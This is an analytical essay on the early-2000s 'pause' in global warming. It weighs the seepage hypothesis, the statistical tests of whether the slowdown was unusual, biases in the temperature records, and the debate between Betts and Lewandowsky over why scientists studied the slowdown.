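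The IPCC's *Observed changes in the climate system*, part of the summary of the whole assessment, describes 1998–2012 without using the word "hiatus". It gives the warming trend for those years as 0.05°C a decade, with a range from –0.05 to 0.15. It warns that short trends are "very sensitive to the beginning and end dates" and notes that this one starts with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so.

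The more technical parts of the 2013 report kept "hiatus" and defined it as "the reduction in GMST trend during 1998–2012" compared with 1951–2012, where GMST is global mean surface temperature. Curry (2013) reproduces the sentence in *IPCC's pause 'logic'*. The IPCC attributed the reduction about equally to natural variability within the climate system and to a weaker push from outside it, mainly because of volcanic eruptions and a dip in the solar cycle. It had medium confidence in this split.

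Contrarians affected this report, since delegates spent hours on a few sentences with them in mind, but those sentences came out more careful about short trends. "Hiatus" survived in the technical text, which scientists wrote for other specialists. Fewer people there were thinking about how a hostile reader might use the word. This fits the claim that scientists adopted the framing unwittingly, and it suggests that open worry about contrarians can improve the wording.

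Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who reviewed the sea level chapter, thought the report's authors might have felt pressure to address the slowdown. He believed that public debate had triggered much of the scientific interest in it. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Media Pushed Climate Change 'Pause' Into the Mainstream*, despite the care taken in Stockholm, journalists at the news conference that followed asked "question after question" about the "pause" while the IPCC's scientists were trying to talk about the human role in warming.

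### The fast warming that never got a name

Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that an equally unusual spell of fast warming came just before the slowdown and that hardly anyone wrote about it. If climate scientists had studied the slowdown only because it was unusual, the fast warming should have interested them as much.

They calculated the trend for each of the 31 fifteen-year periods from 1970–84 to 2000–14. In a version of the British temperature record that corrects for gaps in coverage, such as the Arctic, the trend for 1992–2006 was 0.14°C a decade above the long-term rate. The trend for 1998–2012, the IPCC's "hiatus", was only 0.06°C a decade below it.

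To compare the fast and slow periods across temperature records, they measured how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) each trend lay from the average of all 31. In three of the four records, the fast period was further from the average than any of the recent slow ones. In HadCRUT4, which has little Arctic data, the fast period and the slowest recent one were almost equally far from the average, at 1.86 standard deviations above it and 1.90 below.

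The fast period did receive some attention. Rahmstorf told Lewandowsky that he and his colleagues had pointed out the rapid warming of 1990–2006 in a 2007 paper in *Science*. The first reason they gave was "intrinsic variability within the climate system". They handled the fast spell much as Lewandowsky and his co-authors think everyone should have handled the slow one. Similarly, the IPCC refused that year to plot a 15-year trend, which would have fallen largely within the fast spell and looked alarming. In its 2013 box on the hiatus, the IPCC also mentioned that warming in the 15 years to 1998 had outpaced 93 of 114 model simulations, but only in passing while discussing the slowdown.

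Goddard (2014), a specialist in climate variability at Columbia University who was not part of the group, had noticed the imbalance before the seepage paper appeared. She remarked in one of the special issues that "no one really talks about the other side of this situation: global warming acceleration", referring to a longer period, from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. In the same article she used "hiatus" freely and wrote that the reason for the slower rate "seems mysterious", before showing that natural variability could account for it.

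Richard Betts answered the asymmetry argument by saying that rapid warming after 1992 surprised nobody, because the cooling from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was wearing off. Lewandowsky replied that Betts was discussing the seven years from 1992 to 1998, while the paper was about the 15 years up to 2007, and that neither Pinatubo nor the El Niño of 1998 readily explained all of the 15-year periods it covered. This is true, but a trend that starts in 1992 is still steeper because it begins in the unusually cool years just after the eruption. Starting in 1998 flattens the later trend in much the same way. Betts's point therefore still has some force, since scientists have less reason to write papers about a swing whose cause they already know.

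The comparison also rests on fewer than 31 independent trends. Neighbouring periods share 14 of their 15 years, and the record from 1970 to 2014 has room for only three periods that do not overlap. The fast and slow periods share the nine years from 1998 to 2006. This weakens any claim that the fast period was more remarkable than the slow one. It weakens the case for a "pause" even more, because most of the years in the slow period also fall in the exceptionally fast one.

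The gap in attention is probably real, given Goddard's remark and the absence of any comparable label for fast warming, but nobody has measured it directly. Risbey and colleagues found their 224 papers by searching for "pause" and "hiatus", and a fast spell that never got a name is much harder to search for. They simply state that there was little research on it. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, the seepage authors believed that without the contrarians' campaigns, scientists would most likely have treated the slowdown just as calmly. The difference in attention makes that believable, but scientists may also have had other reasons to find slow warming more interesting than fast warming.

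### A blind test with economists

Lewandowsky and colleagues also wanted to know whether the data would persuade someone with no stake in the climate debate that growth had stopped. In an earlier experiment, Lewandowsky had shown lay people a graph of global temperatures, labelled as temperatures for some and as a share price for others, and asked them to extend it. Both groups continued it upwards, but less steeply than the long-term trend implied, as people generally do when they extend a graph. This suggested that people might be too sensitive to any slowing, so the researchers next asked experts directly about a pause.

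A survey firm recruited 25 economists online. All had at least a master's degree in economics or a related field, and 21 had five or more years of professional experience. They saw a graph of global temperature up to 2010, relabeled "world agricultural output", beside a statement by a "Mr. X.", whom the researchers described as a prominent Australian critic of conventional economics. The statement reworded Carter's public claims about warming as claims about farming. In 2006, Mr. X. had said that "There IS a problem with the growth in world agricultural output" and that the growth had "stopped in 1998". More recently, he had said that there was "no trend" and that 2010 was not significantly more productive than 1998.

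The economists rated their agreement with six judgements of Mr. X's claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Judgement | Economists who agreed (of 25) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The data confirm the claim | 9 | 2.84 |
| The data contradict the claim | 17 | 4.12 |
| The claim is misleading | 19 | 4.28 |
| The claim is ill-informed | 19 | 4.04 |
| If Mr. X. is not incompetent, the claim is fraudulent | 16 | 3.84 |
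| The claim fits the data in a narrow sense, but the data do not show that growth has ended | 13 | 3.60 |

The first four means differ from the midpoint by more than chance would readily explain, and the last two do not. So most of the economists rejected the claim without knowing it was about climate. Hiding the topic is the main strength of the design, because political loyalty could not have decided their answers. Still, nine of the 25 thought the data confirmed what Mr. X. said, a sizeable minority for a claim the researchers consider plainly wrong.

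The description of Mr. X may have biased the result, because economists who read that a man is a critic of conventional economics have a reason to distrust him before they look at the graph. The researchers could have checked for this by attributing the same statement to a respected economist, or by asking for opinions of an accurate statement from the same man. The Shaping Tomorrow's World article *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate in a blind test* describes a larger follow-up that partly addressed this. The researchers disguised a range of contrarian claims as statements about economic or population trends and gave them to economists and statisticians, who again found them misleading and incompatible with the data. This time the experts also judged mainstream statements.

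For the seepage hypothesis, the bigger limitation is that the economists judged Carter's claim, not the scientists'. By 2013 many climate scientists were claiming only that warming had slowed, and nobody asked the economists whether the growth in farm output had slowed after 1998. The test is evidence against the early papers that described a period with no warming trend, and against using a word that means a stop. But the economists thought they were looking at harvests, so they could not judge whether a decade of slower warming should puzzle climate scientists, who know how much heat the planet is absorbing and what the models had predicted.

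## Whether the slowdown was statistically unusual

If the slow warming after 1998 was a real anomaly, climate scientists had an ordinary reason to study it, and contrarian pressure isn't needed to explain their interest. The large number of papers is harder to explain if a steady warming trend produces such spells every couple of decades. The term "pause" was used for two claims, that warming had stopped and that it had only slowed, which need separate tests.

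### One period or many

*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) treats each year's global temperature as an underlying signal plus noise, meaning short-term variation. The trend is the rate at which the signal changes. Researchers estimate it by fitting a straight line to the yearly figures, but over short periods noise makes the slope of that line vary even if the signal rises at a constant rate. The paper calls a slowdown significant only if the observed temperatures would have been very unlikely had the earlier trend and noise both continued unchanged.

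A rough calculation starts with the scatter of yearly temperatures around the trend, which has had a standard deviation of about 0.1°C since the early 1970s. For a line fitted through n years, the standard error of the slope (the typical size of its error) is that standard deviation divided by the square root of n(n² − 1)/12. With 15 years the square root is about 16.7, so the standard error is 0.006°C a year, or 0.06°C a decade. In 2013 the IPCC put the trend for 1998–2012 at 0.05°C a decade, which is 0.12°C, or two standard errors, below the long-term rate of 0.17°C. If the world were warming steadily at the long-term rate, a 15-year period drawn at random would have a trend that low only about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

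The 2% figure applies to a period picked at random, but people noticed 1998–2012 because its trend was low. Bob Carter had argued that warming stopped in 1998, and scientists who later tested a period starting that year were testing one that had already caught people's attention. Correcting for this selection bias requires estimating how often a steady trend would produce at least one period that slow somewhere in the record.

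A 43-year record contains almost three separate 15-year periods. If three independent periods each have about a 2% chance of being that low, the probability that at least one will be is between 6% and 7%. The record also contains 29 overlapping 15-year periods, and if those were independent, the probability would be 48%. Because they overlap, they aren't independent, and the true probability is between these two figures.

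Rahmstorf and his co-authors used simulations to estimate how likely such a slowdown was to occur by chance. They measured the trend and the noise from 1972 up to the start of the supposed slowdown, generated 10,000 artificial records with the same trend and amount of random noise, and counted how many contained at least one period as slow as the real one. They did this for two periods that other researchers had proposed, using both HadCRUT4, a British record with little Arctic data, and GISTEMP, a NASA record that covers nearly the whole globe.

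| Period | Record | Trend (°C a decade) | Simulations with a period at least as slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | HadCRUT4 | 0.03 | 31% |
| 2001–2014 | GISTEMP | 0.07 | 73% |
| 2000–2012 | HadCRUT4 | 0.06 | 65% |
| 2000–2012 | GISTEMP | 0.10 | 96% |

For a single random period, the chance of matching the 2001–2014 trend would have been under 2% in HadCRUT4 and under 10% in GISTEMP. The trend is unremarkable after allowing for how the period was selected. In the last row of the table, a spell that slow is so likely that not finding one would have been significant.

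Rahmstorf and colleagues compare the mistake to a test for loaded dice. Two ones on the first roll are some reason for suspicion, since fair dice do this once in 36 rolls on average. But fair dice will more often than not produce two ones at some point in 30 rolls, so seeing them then is no reason for suspicion. The simulation may still overstate how unusual the slowdown was. It took the length of 14 years as given, although that was also chosen after seeing the data, and it ignored any tendency for a warm or cool year to carry over into the next, which would make slow spells more common.

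### The jump at the start of the line

Apart from selection bias in the choice of years, fitting a line to 1998–2012 alone creates a separate problem, because the fit ignores where the earlier trend had got to by 1998. In HadCRUT3, the version of the British record that preceded HadCRUT4, the line for 1970–1998 ends well below the point where the line for 1998–2012 begins. Together the two lines show temperature jumping in 1998 and then staying almost flat, so reporting only the flat part leaves out the warming in the jump.

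Statisticians call a trend "broken" if the line from 1998 doesn't have to meet the line for earlier years. In a continuous trend, the slope may change in 1998 but the two lines must meet there. Risbey and colleagues calculated the trend from 1998 both ways, using the data available at each date. HadCRUT3 showed almost no warming for end years from 2008 to 2012 when they used broken trends, but with continuous trends every record showed warming of at least 0.1°C a decade at every date.

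The jump also makes a slowdown look more significant than it is. A line that can restart at any height has an extra degree of freedom, so it will fit the data better even if nothing has changed, and a fair test has to allow for that. Rahmstorf and his co-authors used the Chow test, which gives the probability that chance alone would make two separate lines fit at least that much better than one. With a break in 2001, that probability was about 6% for HadCRUT4 and 30% for the record of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Neither result is significant at the 5% level, even with no allowance for selection. When they required the lines to meet, none of five records showed a change of slope at even 80% confidence.

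A defender of the slowdown could object that requiring trend lines to be continuous prejudges the result, since the climate might really have shifted in the late 1990s. Rahmstorf and his co-authors suspect that a sudden jump in the underlying temperature is unphysical, and Risbey and his co-authors think that anyone who proposes one should give a physical reason for it. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) tested both continuous and broken trend lines. They searched four temperature records, up to 2023, for any year in which the trend had changed, with a statistical correction for searching many possible years. With continuous lines they found one change, around 1970, when modern warming began. With broken lines they found one, in 1963. Neither method found a change around 1998. None of the five researchers had worked on the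 seepage papers, so this is a more independent check than the work of Rahmstorf and Foster, who are both co-authors of Risbey's review.

### Missing Arctic data and a bias at sea

Part of the slowdown came from gaps in thermometer coverage. The Arctic has recently warmed two to three times as fast as the globe, but it has few weather stations. HadCRUT and NOAA averaged only the areas with data, so they left out much of the fastest warming. GISTEMP filled most of the gap by estimating temperatures from the nearest measurements. In late 2013 Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way did the same for HadCRUT4. They started from HadCRUT4's own measurements, so the difference between their version and the original shows how much the missing areas mattered.

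The other problem was in the sea surface data. Ships have long measured the temperature of the water they draw in to cool their engines, and these readings tend to be slightly too warm. Drifting and moored buoys measure the sea directly, so their growing share of the measurements lowered the average slightly without any cooling of the sea. The table gives the state of each record according to Risbey and his co-authors.

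| Record | Share of the globe with data, 1981–2010 | Correction of the ship–buoy bias |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT3 | 82% | None |
| HadCRUT4 (from November 2012) | 85% | Partial |
| NOAA | 91% | From mid-2015 |
| GISTEMP | 99% | From mid-2015 |
| Cowtan and Way (from November 2013) | 100% | Partial |
| Berkeley Earth (from March 2014) | 100% | Partial |

These biases considerably affect 15-year trends but hardly change the warming measured over a century, on which all the records agree closely. The switch from HadCRUT3 to HadCRUT4 alone raised the trend since 1998 by about 0.05°C a decade, as much as the trend the IPCC reported in 2013.

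Between 2012 and 2014, as the IPCC was completing its fifth assessment, HadCRUT4, NOAA and GISTEMP gave similar low trends for different reasons. HadCRUT4 was low mainly because it lacked Arctic data, and the two American records were low because nobody had yet corrected their sea temperatures. A reader at the time could reasonably have mistaken this agreement for confirmation. When NOAA's scientists corrected the sea temperatures in 2015, they found more warming in the recent period, and a separate study by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later confirmed their analysis, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2017) recounts.

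### Tests on the data of the time

Risbey and his co-authors ran their tests twice, once with the temperature records as they stood in each year and once with the corrected versions of early 2017. The first set of tests avoided unfairly faulting a scientist in 2010 for ignoring a correction made in 2015. For GISTEMP alone, they had collected 113 versions. They also tried every combination of dates that the published papers on the "pause" had used.

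The first test was of the claim that warming had stopped. It used trends over the 3 to 25 years leading up to each end year from 1989 to 2016 to find how many years it took for warming to become statistically significant. Trends over less than about ten years could be positive or negative. Rejecting the hypothesis of no warming took up to 17 years with broken trends, but only 12 with continuous trends. The "pause" was not unusual by this measure, because warming had taken just as long to become significant during an earlier slowdown. The results were similar for HadCRUT and GISTEMP, and for the old and the corrected data.

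Most papers on the "pause" looked at fewer years than that. Lewandowsky and colleagues showed in 2015 that if researchers treat a short trend without statistical significance as a pause, global warming was paused for between 30% and 43% of a 30-year period in which the surface warmed by about 0.6°C. The 14-year trend up to each year fell short of significance in 10 of the 30 years, and the 13-year trend did so in 13.

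Risbey and his co-authors next tested the weaker claim, that warming had slowed. They used much the same method as Rahmstorf, with 1,000 simulated records for each supposed pause. They counted a pause as unusual if fewer than 5% of the simulations contained an equally long period with a lower trend.

The slowdown was not close to statistically unusual in any version of GISTEMP the researchers used. In the corrected HadCRUT data, the share of simulations containing a slower trend never fell below 8%. It fell to 4% or 5% only in the early HadCRUT data, for a few periods of 13, 14 and 16 years. The researchers judged this to be weak evidence because they had tried so many lengths and end dates that some low results were bound to occur, and because neighbouring periods looked ordinary. When they used continuous trends, the share never fell below 10%.

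A researcher could find statistical support for a "pause" only by accepting that the word meant slower warming, allowing an unexplained jump in temperature at the start, preferring HadCRUT to more complete records, and relying on a few isolated periods. Some of these choices seemed more reasonable in 2010 than they do now. HadCRUT was a leading record, and papers on the subject commonly used broken trends, which allow such a jump. But scientists had published on both the gap in Arctic coverage and the effect of the buoys by 2008, before most of the papers on the "pause" appeared.

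Risbey and his co-authors think the first claims of a "pause" would probably never have been made if HadCRUT4 had existed when HadCRUT3 did. Even with HadCRUT3, they argue, the subject would presumably not have caught on if researchers had routinely used continuous trends and allowed for selection. Three of them also wrote the seepage paper, and their diagnosis partly undercuts it, since scientists can use a biased record and an inadequate test without any encouragement from contrarians. For the seepage hypothesis to hold, contrarian pressure has to explain why so many scientists relaxed their usual caution about short trends at the same time, and the statistical tests do not address that question.

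### A change too small to detect

A test may find no significant slowdown because warming did not slow, or because the record is too short and noisy to reveal that it did. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that a 35% change in the warming rate around 2010, up or down, would not become statistically significant until about 2035. For their method to detect a change in 2010 by 2024, the rate would have to shift by at least 84%.

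For the years after 1998, this means warming would have had to nearly stop for 15 years before such a test could confirm a slowdown. The underlying rate could have dropped by a quarter or even a half without being detected. Researchers can detect smaller changes if they first remove the effects of known natural influences such as El Niño. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, this step is the main difference between Beaulieu's study and a later one by Foster and Rahmstorf, which did find a recent acceleration.

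The claim that warming stopped during the "pause" fails because the warming trend is significant over any period long enough to test. The claim that warming slowed is unproven. There was never good statistical evidence of a change in the underlying rate, but the same tests cannot rule out a modest one. It is fair to criticize many of the papers for announcing a new phenomenon without first having the evidence. That criticism applies less to scientists who only wanted to investigate whether warming had slowed.

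### The case for a real slowdown

*Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016) argued that the slowdown was real and well supported by observations. Its 11 authors included Matthew England, Benjamin Santer, Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie. Lewandowsky quoted the opening sentences of papers by all four as signs of seepage.

They calculated trends over every 15-year, 30-year and 50-year period since 1900 in three temperature records. In all three, the 15-year trend up to 2014 was lower than the latest 30-year and 50-year trends, while greenhouse gases were rising fast. They called this a slowdown, not a stop. They also pointed to satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere, which cover nearly the whole globe and so don't have the Arctic coverage problem. These show slower warming too, though they have their own uncertainties. In E&E News' *Mainstream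 scientists say a warming 'slowdown' occurred*, Fyfe insisted that the slowdown appeared even in NOAA's corrected data.

Much of Fyfe and colleagues' argument was about which period to compare the slow years with. NOAA's scientists had found no slowdown when they compared recent warming with 1950–1999. But the temperature hardly rose from the 1950s to the early 1970s, because greenhouse gases were increasing more slowly and pollution particles were cooling the planet. Including those decades lowers the baseline warming rate and makes any later slowing harder to see. Fyfe and colleagues preferred 1972–2001, when human influence on the climate grew fairly steadily and a slow natural cycle in the Pacific stayed in its warm phase. They wrote that warming from 2001 to 2014 was "significantly smaller" than in those years.

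This was a good objection to the NOAA study, but it does not apply to the later tests. Rahmstorf and his co-authors also started their baseline in 1972 and examined the same 14 years, but still found nothing unusual. They criticised Fyfe's group for calling the difference significant without reporting a statistical test. Risbey and his co-authors added that it was unclear whether the group had allowed for selection or for the jump.

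Fyfe and his co-authors could answer that they chose their dates for physical reasons, not simply to find a low trend. They started in 2001 to avoid the large El Niño of 1998 and the cool La Niña that followed. Beaulieu and her co-authors acknowledge that the statistical penalty for selecting a date is smaller if evidence other than the temperature record fixes it in advance. However, researchers worked out the Pacific's role largely because they were already trying to explain the slow years, so the choice of date was not independent of those years. Even the Chow test, which treats the 2001 date as if it had been fixed in advance, did not show a significant break.

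The remaining disagreement is about what "slowdown" means. In the comments on Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, a reader who works in statistics told Ed Hawkins of the University of Reading, one of Fyfe's co-authors, that there was no evidence of a change in the underlying rate of warming. Hawkins replied, "Probably the underlying rate hasn't changed", but said that the rate observed at the surface clearly had. On this account both sides are right, because Fyfe's group was describing what the temperature did, natural fluctuations included, while Risbey and Rahmstorf were asking whether it did anything that a steady trend with the usual fluctuations would not do.

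Hawkins thought it was more important to ask what had caused the slowdown than whether it was statistically significant. He pointed out that the result of a significance test depends on the noise model it assumes, and that one contrarian report had used a model so permissive that even the whole historical rise in temperature was not significant. He thought that explaining the "wiggles" mattered as much as explaining the trend, and called Lewandowsky's suggestion that such work departed from long-standing practice "utterly bizarre and simply wrong". He considered the period unusual mainly because warming had fallen behind climate model projections, which is a different comparison from the one Risbey and Rahmstorf tested.

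The two sides were close on wording. Fyfe and his co-authors regretted the use of "pause" and "hiatus" and suggested "temporary slowdown" or "decadal fluctuation" instead. Lewandowsky preferred "fluctuation" but told a reader that "slowdown" was a good term too.

### The IPCC's verdict in 2021

A box in *Human Influence on the Climate System*, part of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, expresses very high confidence that the slower warming of 1998–2012 was a "temporary event". It names much the same causes as the IPCC did in 2013: natural variability, volcanic eruptions and a quieter sun. The oceans kept gaining heat throughout, and extreme heat on land kept increasing. Four of the box's six contributors, Fyfe, Hawkins, Kosaka and Nathan Gillett, had co-written the 2016 paper, so it is unsurprising that the box treats the slowdown as a real event with causes. But it also notes that such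 variations are not unique to those years and will recur, as Lewandowsky and Risbey had argued. The box uses "slower warming" and "slowdown" where the 2013 report used "hiatus".

It also revised the figure that had started the argument, a warming trend of 0.05°C a decade for 1998–2012. By 2021 the latest records put that trend at between 0.12 and 0.14°C a decade, mainly because of better sea surface data and estimates for places without measurements, above all the Arctic. HadCRUT4, which had shown the lowest trend of the updated records a few years earlier, at 0.06°C, was succeeded by HadCRUT5, which gave 0.12°C.

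A trend of 0.13°C a decade is about two thirds of a standard error below the long-term rate, compared with two standard errors in the earlier calculation. About a quarter of randomly chosen 15-year periods would be at least that slow, before allowing for the fact that this period was picked because it looked slow. Scientists writing between 2009 and 2014 did not have the 0.13°C figure. Many were trying to explain a trend of 0.05°C a decade or less, and errors and gaps in the measurements caused more than half of the shortfall they saw.

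## Other explanations for the research on the slowdown

Scientists had several ordinary reasons to study the slow warming they saw between 2009 and 2014. Climate scientists had long worked on natural variability, governments wanted forecasts for the coming decade, journalists kept asking about the "pause", and climate models had projected more warming than thermometers recorded. If these reasons account for the research, contrarian pressure may have added little.

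### Variability research and ten-year forecasts

Scientists were studying temperature swings lasting a decade or more long before contrarians took an interest. A reader of Sou's blog pointed to a 1978 paper that discussed the cooling since the 1940s and suggested that the climate might vary on its own, without being driven by the sun, volcanoes or people. Such research has continued. The Met Office's *Causes of variability in long-term warming* describes a study by Chris Folland and colleagues that goes back to 1891 and confirms the influence of a slow natural cycle in the Pacific.

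Richard Betts relied on this history in his critique of the seepage paper, writing that short-term variability had received plenty of attention in the 1990s. He attributed any recent increase in the visibility of such work to better communication, more specific research questions and "evolving capabilities". One new capability was forecasting the next decade, which governments wanted to help them plan how to adapt. Ordinary climate projections are not designed to predict the timing of natural swings. A decadal forecast starts the model from the measured state of the oceans, in the hope of matching the real swings for a few years.

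In 2008 a German group published two forecasts in *Nature*, for 2000–2010 and 2005–2015. Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues (2008), writing on the blog RealClimate, described the group as "predicting a pause in global warming". The forecasts gave climate scientists something from their own field to check against measured temperatures. But in the same post, Rahmstorf and colleagues complained that a "rather misguided media discussion" about whether warming had stopped had already begun. By then scientific and public interest overlapped, and the two cannot be separated by dates alone.

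Lewandowsky agreed with Betts that governments increasingly wanted decadal predictions, but replied that this had nothing to do with seepage. He was right about the framing, since scientists can forecast the next decade without treating a flat one as a challenge to greenhouse theory. But the demand for predictions is relevant to his other complaint, that the slowdown received undue attention. Once governments were asking about the next ten years, a ten-year swing deserved more study than it had deserved in 1995.

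### Journalists' questions

Journalists' questions gave scientists another reason to study the slowdown. Gregory Hollin and Warren Pearce analysed the IPCC's 2013 news conference, where reporters repeatedly asked about the "pause". In a passage that Sou quotes on her blog, HotWhopper (2015), they wrote that the speakers dismissed the period as too short after relying on a similarly short one themselves, "thus becoming incoherent as to 'what counts' as scientific evidence". Sou thought this criticism was badly mistaken. Even if she was right, scientists who expected such questions had a practical reason to prepare a better answer.

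The Met Office's reports on the "pause" that year acknowledged the public argument. The second said that the lack of further warming had "prompted speculation" that human-caused warming was over or would be much smaller than predicted. Iselin Medhaug and Erich Fischer, climate scientists at ETH Zurich, wrote in *What's left of the warming pause* (Sonnenseite, 2017) that the hiatus "was born in the blogosphere", that sceptics' blogs drew in the mainstream media, and that "considerable pressure from outside the scientific community sparked many interesting research projects".

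Journalists' questions are therefore only partly a rival explanation, because contrarians had supplied some of them. Medhaug and Fischer were not among the seepage authors, but their account supports Lewandowsky's modest claim that contrarians helped to make scientists re-examine their data and models. However, their account describes a choice of topic, while seepage is defined as a slip in scientific standards. A field can take up its opponents' question and still answer it by its usual standards.

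### Models that ran too warm

Betts thought his colleagues simply wanted to know "why temperatures did not do what they had predicted them to do". The IPCC's 2013 report found that 111 of 114 model simulations warmed faster over 1998–2012 than the HadCRUT4 temperature record showed, even after allowing for the uncertainty in that record. The simulations warmed by an average of 0.21°C a decade, compared with 0.04°C in the record. The IPCC listed three possible causes, which could have acted together: natural variability, wrong assumptions about outside influences such as volcanoes, and models that responded too strongly to greenhouse gases.

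The third possibility mattered a great deal because it would have meant less warming in future. This is a sound scientific reason to investigate, whether or not the slowdown was statistically unusual. A trend can be an ordinary fluctuation around the long-term rate and still be lower than the trend in nearly every model run.

The gap also weakens the comparison with earlier fast warming. Only three simulations were as slow as the record after 1998, whereas 21 had warmed at least as fast as the real world in the 15 years ending in 1998. Measured against the models, the slow spell was the more surprising of the two. (The fast period that Lewandowsky and his colleagues chose ended eight years later, so the IPCC's figures do not settle the matter for that one.)

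Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'*, explained most of the mismatch between models and measurements. They found that researchers had reached opposite conclusions largely because they used different definitions of "hiatus" and different datasets. The model average agreed well with measurements once the team gave the models the actual solar activity and volcanic particles, accounted for the observed temperature swings in the Pacific, and allowed for the areas without thermometers, above all the Arctic. Better records also narrowed the gap. The trend of about 0.13°C a decade that the IPCC reported in 2021 closes roughly half of the original gap.

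Lewandowsky and Risbey had already helped to show that models match the recent warming trend once the timing of natural swings is taken into account. El Niños occur in different years in each simulation, so averaging many simulations smooths them out, while the real world follows a single course. A fair comparison uses the runs in which the Pacific happens to be in the same phase as the real one.

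They might therefore say that scientists should have expected the mismatch. But it took research to find that out, and Medhaug and Fischer wrote that chance alone became a less likely explanation with every year the slowdown lasted. The model gap is the best of the rival explanations. It explains why so many capable people worked on the subject and why interest grew over time, but not why some papers defined the "pause" as an absence of warming, left out the dates, or opened by contrasting it with rising greenhouse gases rather than with a projection.

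Scientists' communication may have helped make the slowdown surprising. Medhaug and Fischer thought scientists had focused so much on the long-term trend that they neglected to say how easily natural variations could hide it. Climate Home News' *Leading UK climate modeller Richard Betts talks uncertainty* similarly suggests that the furore might never have happened if the IPCC and the Met Office had stressed variability. If the public expected steady warming, the slowdown would have seemed puzzling even without contrarians.

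### The exchange between Betts and Lewandowsky

Betts published his critique in May 2015 on *And Then There's Physics*, a blog that defends mainstream climate science. He also let *Watts Up With That*, a leading contrarian blog, repost it, which made the seepage paper's supporters less receptive to the critique.

In his first argument, Betts got the dates wrong. "Seepage" had said that scientists paid less attention to variability when warming was fast, and he took this to mean 1992–1998. The paper was about the 15 years up to 2007 and included a chart of them. Betts later explained that he had assumed a faster spell because the paper used the word "catastrophic", which he could not imagine anyone applying to 1992–2007. The paper used the word ironically, to make the point that if observers in 2007 had reasoned as people did in 2013, journals would have filled with articles about runaway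 warming. Betts replied that the dates made no difference to his argument about scientists' motives. That is fair, but they did matter to his claim that the end of the cooling from Mount Pinatubo fully explained the fast spell.

Betts was also perplexed that Lewandowsky and his co-authors seemed unaware of earlier research on variability. Lewandowsky answered that they knew of this research and had contributed to it. Much of Betts's critique defended research that the paper had not condemned. The paper called such research "legitimate and fruitful", and said that work on short-term fluctuations was seepage only if it uncritically adopted the language of a "pause" or "hiatus".

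According to King's *Are climate scientists cowed by sceptics?*, Betts accepted that talk of the "pause" was common among British climate scientists but saw no sign that they were "shying away" from the risks of severe warming. He cited papers and conferences on warming beyond 4°C, which are good evidence that the word had not made them timid about everything else. He also suggested that open discussion of the "pause" might have increased public trust in scientists, since people in Britain widely accepted climate science. This is less convincing, because that acceptance could have had many other causes.

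Instead of replying to the point about severe warming, Lewandowsky argued that loose talk carries risks. He mentioned the Italian scientists who faced manslaughter charges after the L'Aquila earthquake for allegedly failing to warn residents. The comparison is strained because climate scientists who wrote about a "pause" were still warning of long-term warming, often in the same paper.

By the end of their exchange, Betts and Lewandowsky were mostly explaining different things. Betts gave good reasons for scientists to study the slowdown, and Lewandowsky gave examples of scientists describing it badly. The psychological explanation applies only to the bad descriptions, which could also result from habit, haste or the wish to write a striking first sentence.

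### Who used the words first

Betts also objected, in the comments on Sou's blog, that the seepage paper had not tracked "pause" or "hiatus" back through blogs and journals, and he asked Sou to show him where either word was first used. Amelia Sharman, a geographer at the London School of Economics who was studying how controversy affects climate scientists, made the same objection more formally in *The impact of controversy on the production of scientific knowledge* (2015). She noted that the paper called the framing "demonstrably created by contrarians" but offered "no traceable evidence" that the terms had begun outside academia and then passed into journals. She also thought it did not show convincingly that scientists who used the words had changed how they interpreted data.

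She also disliked the paper's assumption that science should be immune to outside pressure and to non-experts. Sociologists of science had long argued that values and social pressures are part of how scientists work. But that argument is compatible with the view that some influences make the work worse.

Nerlich's search of news and journal databases, described earlier, partly answered this question. It found "pause" in the news from September 2009 but did not cover blogs. The RealClimate post of May 2008 is more than a year older, and climate scientists wrote it about a forecast by other climate scientists. Oceanographers used the word too. The Met Office's *Pause in upper ocean warming explained* applied it to the years 2003–2010, when the top 700 metres of the ocean stopped gaining heat "despite continued increases in greenhouse gases". This is the same contrast that Lewandowsky treats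 as a sign of seepage, applied here to ocean heat.

This evidence doesn't identify the first use of the word "pause", but it makes a contrarian origin look doubtful. The claim that warming had stopped, however, was circulating in newspapers by 2006. In a 2017 letter, Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes wrote that "the idea that warming has paused or stopped" came from contrarian opinion articles, which is easier to defend than a contrarian origin for the terms. To show that the claim influenced research, someone would have to trace it from particular columns and blogs to particular papers, through citations, emails or interviews with the people who wrote the papers.

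### The acceleration debate as a test

"Seepage" argues that scientists studied slow warming extensively but almost ignored an equally unusual fast spell. If contrarian pressure was the reason for this asymmetry, the record warmth since 2023, which is another fast spell, should also attract little research.

Researchers have taken a keen interest in whether global warming has accelerated. *Global warming has accelerated significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) cites a 2022 analysis that discussed an increase in the warming rate from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2009 to 0.35°C in 2010–2019. In 2024, using data up to 2023, Beaulieu and colleagues concluded that a surge was not yet detectable. Foster and Rahmstorf added another year of data, removed the effects of known natural influences and found an acceleration with over 98% confidence. Foster told Carbon Brief that climate scientists already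 agreed the warming rate was higher than before, but "we couldn't prove that statistically".

Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, asked why the answers about acceleration had changed so quickly. One reason was that 2023 and 2024 were exceptionally warm. Another was the choice of test. Tests for a break estimate when the warming rate jumped, so if the rate is rising gradually, they can give a date on which nothing in particular happened. Vera-Valdés instead tested whether the temperature curve bends upwards, and found a statistically significant upward bend in all five major records for 1970–2025, after allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle.

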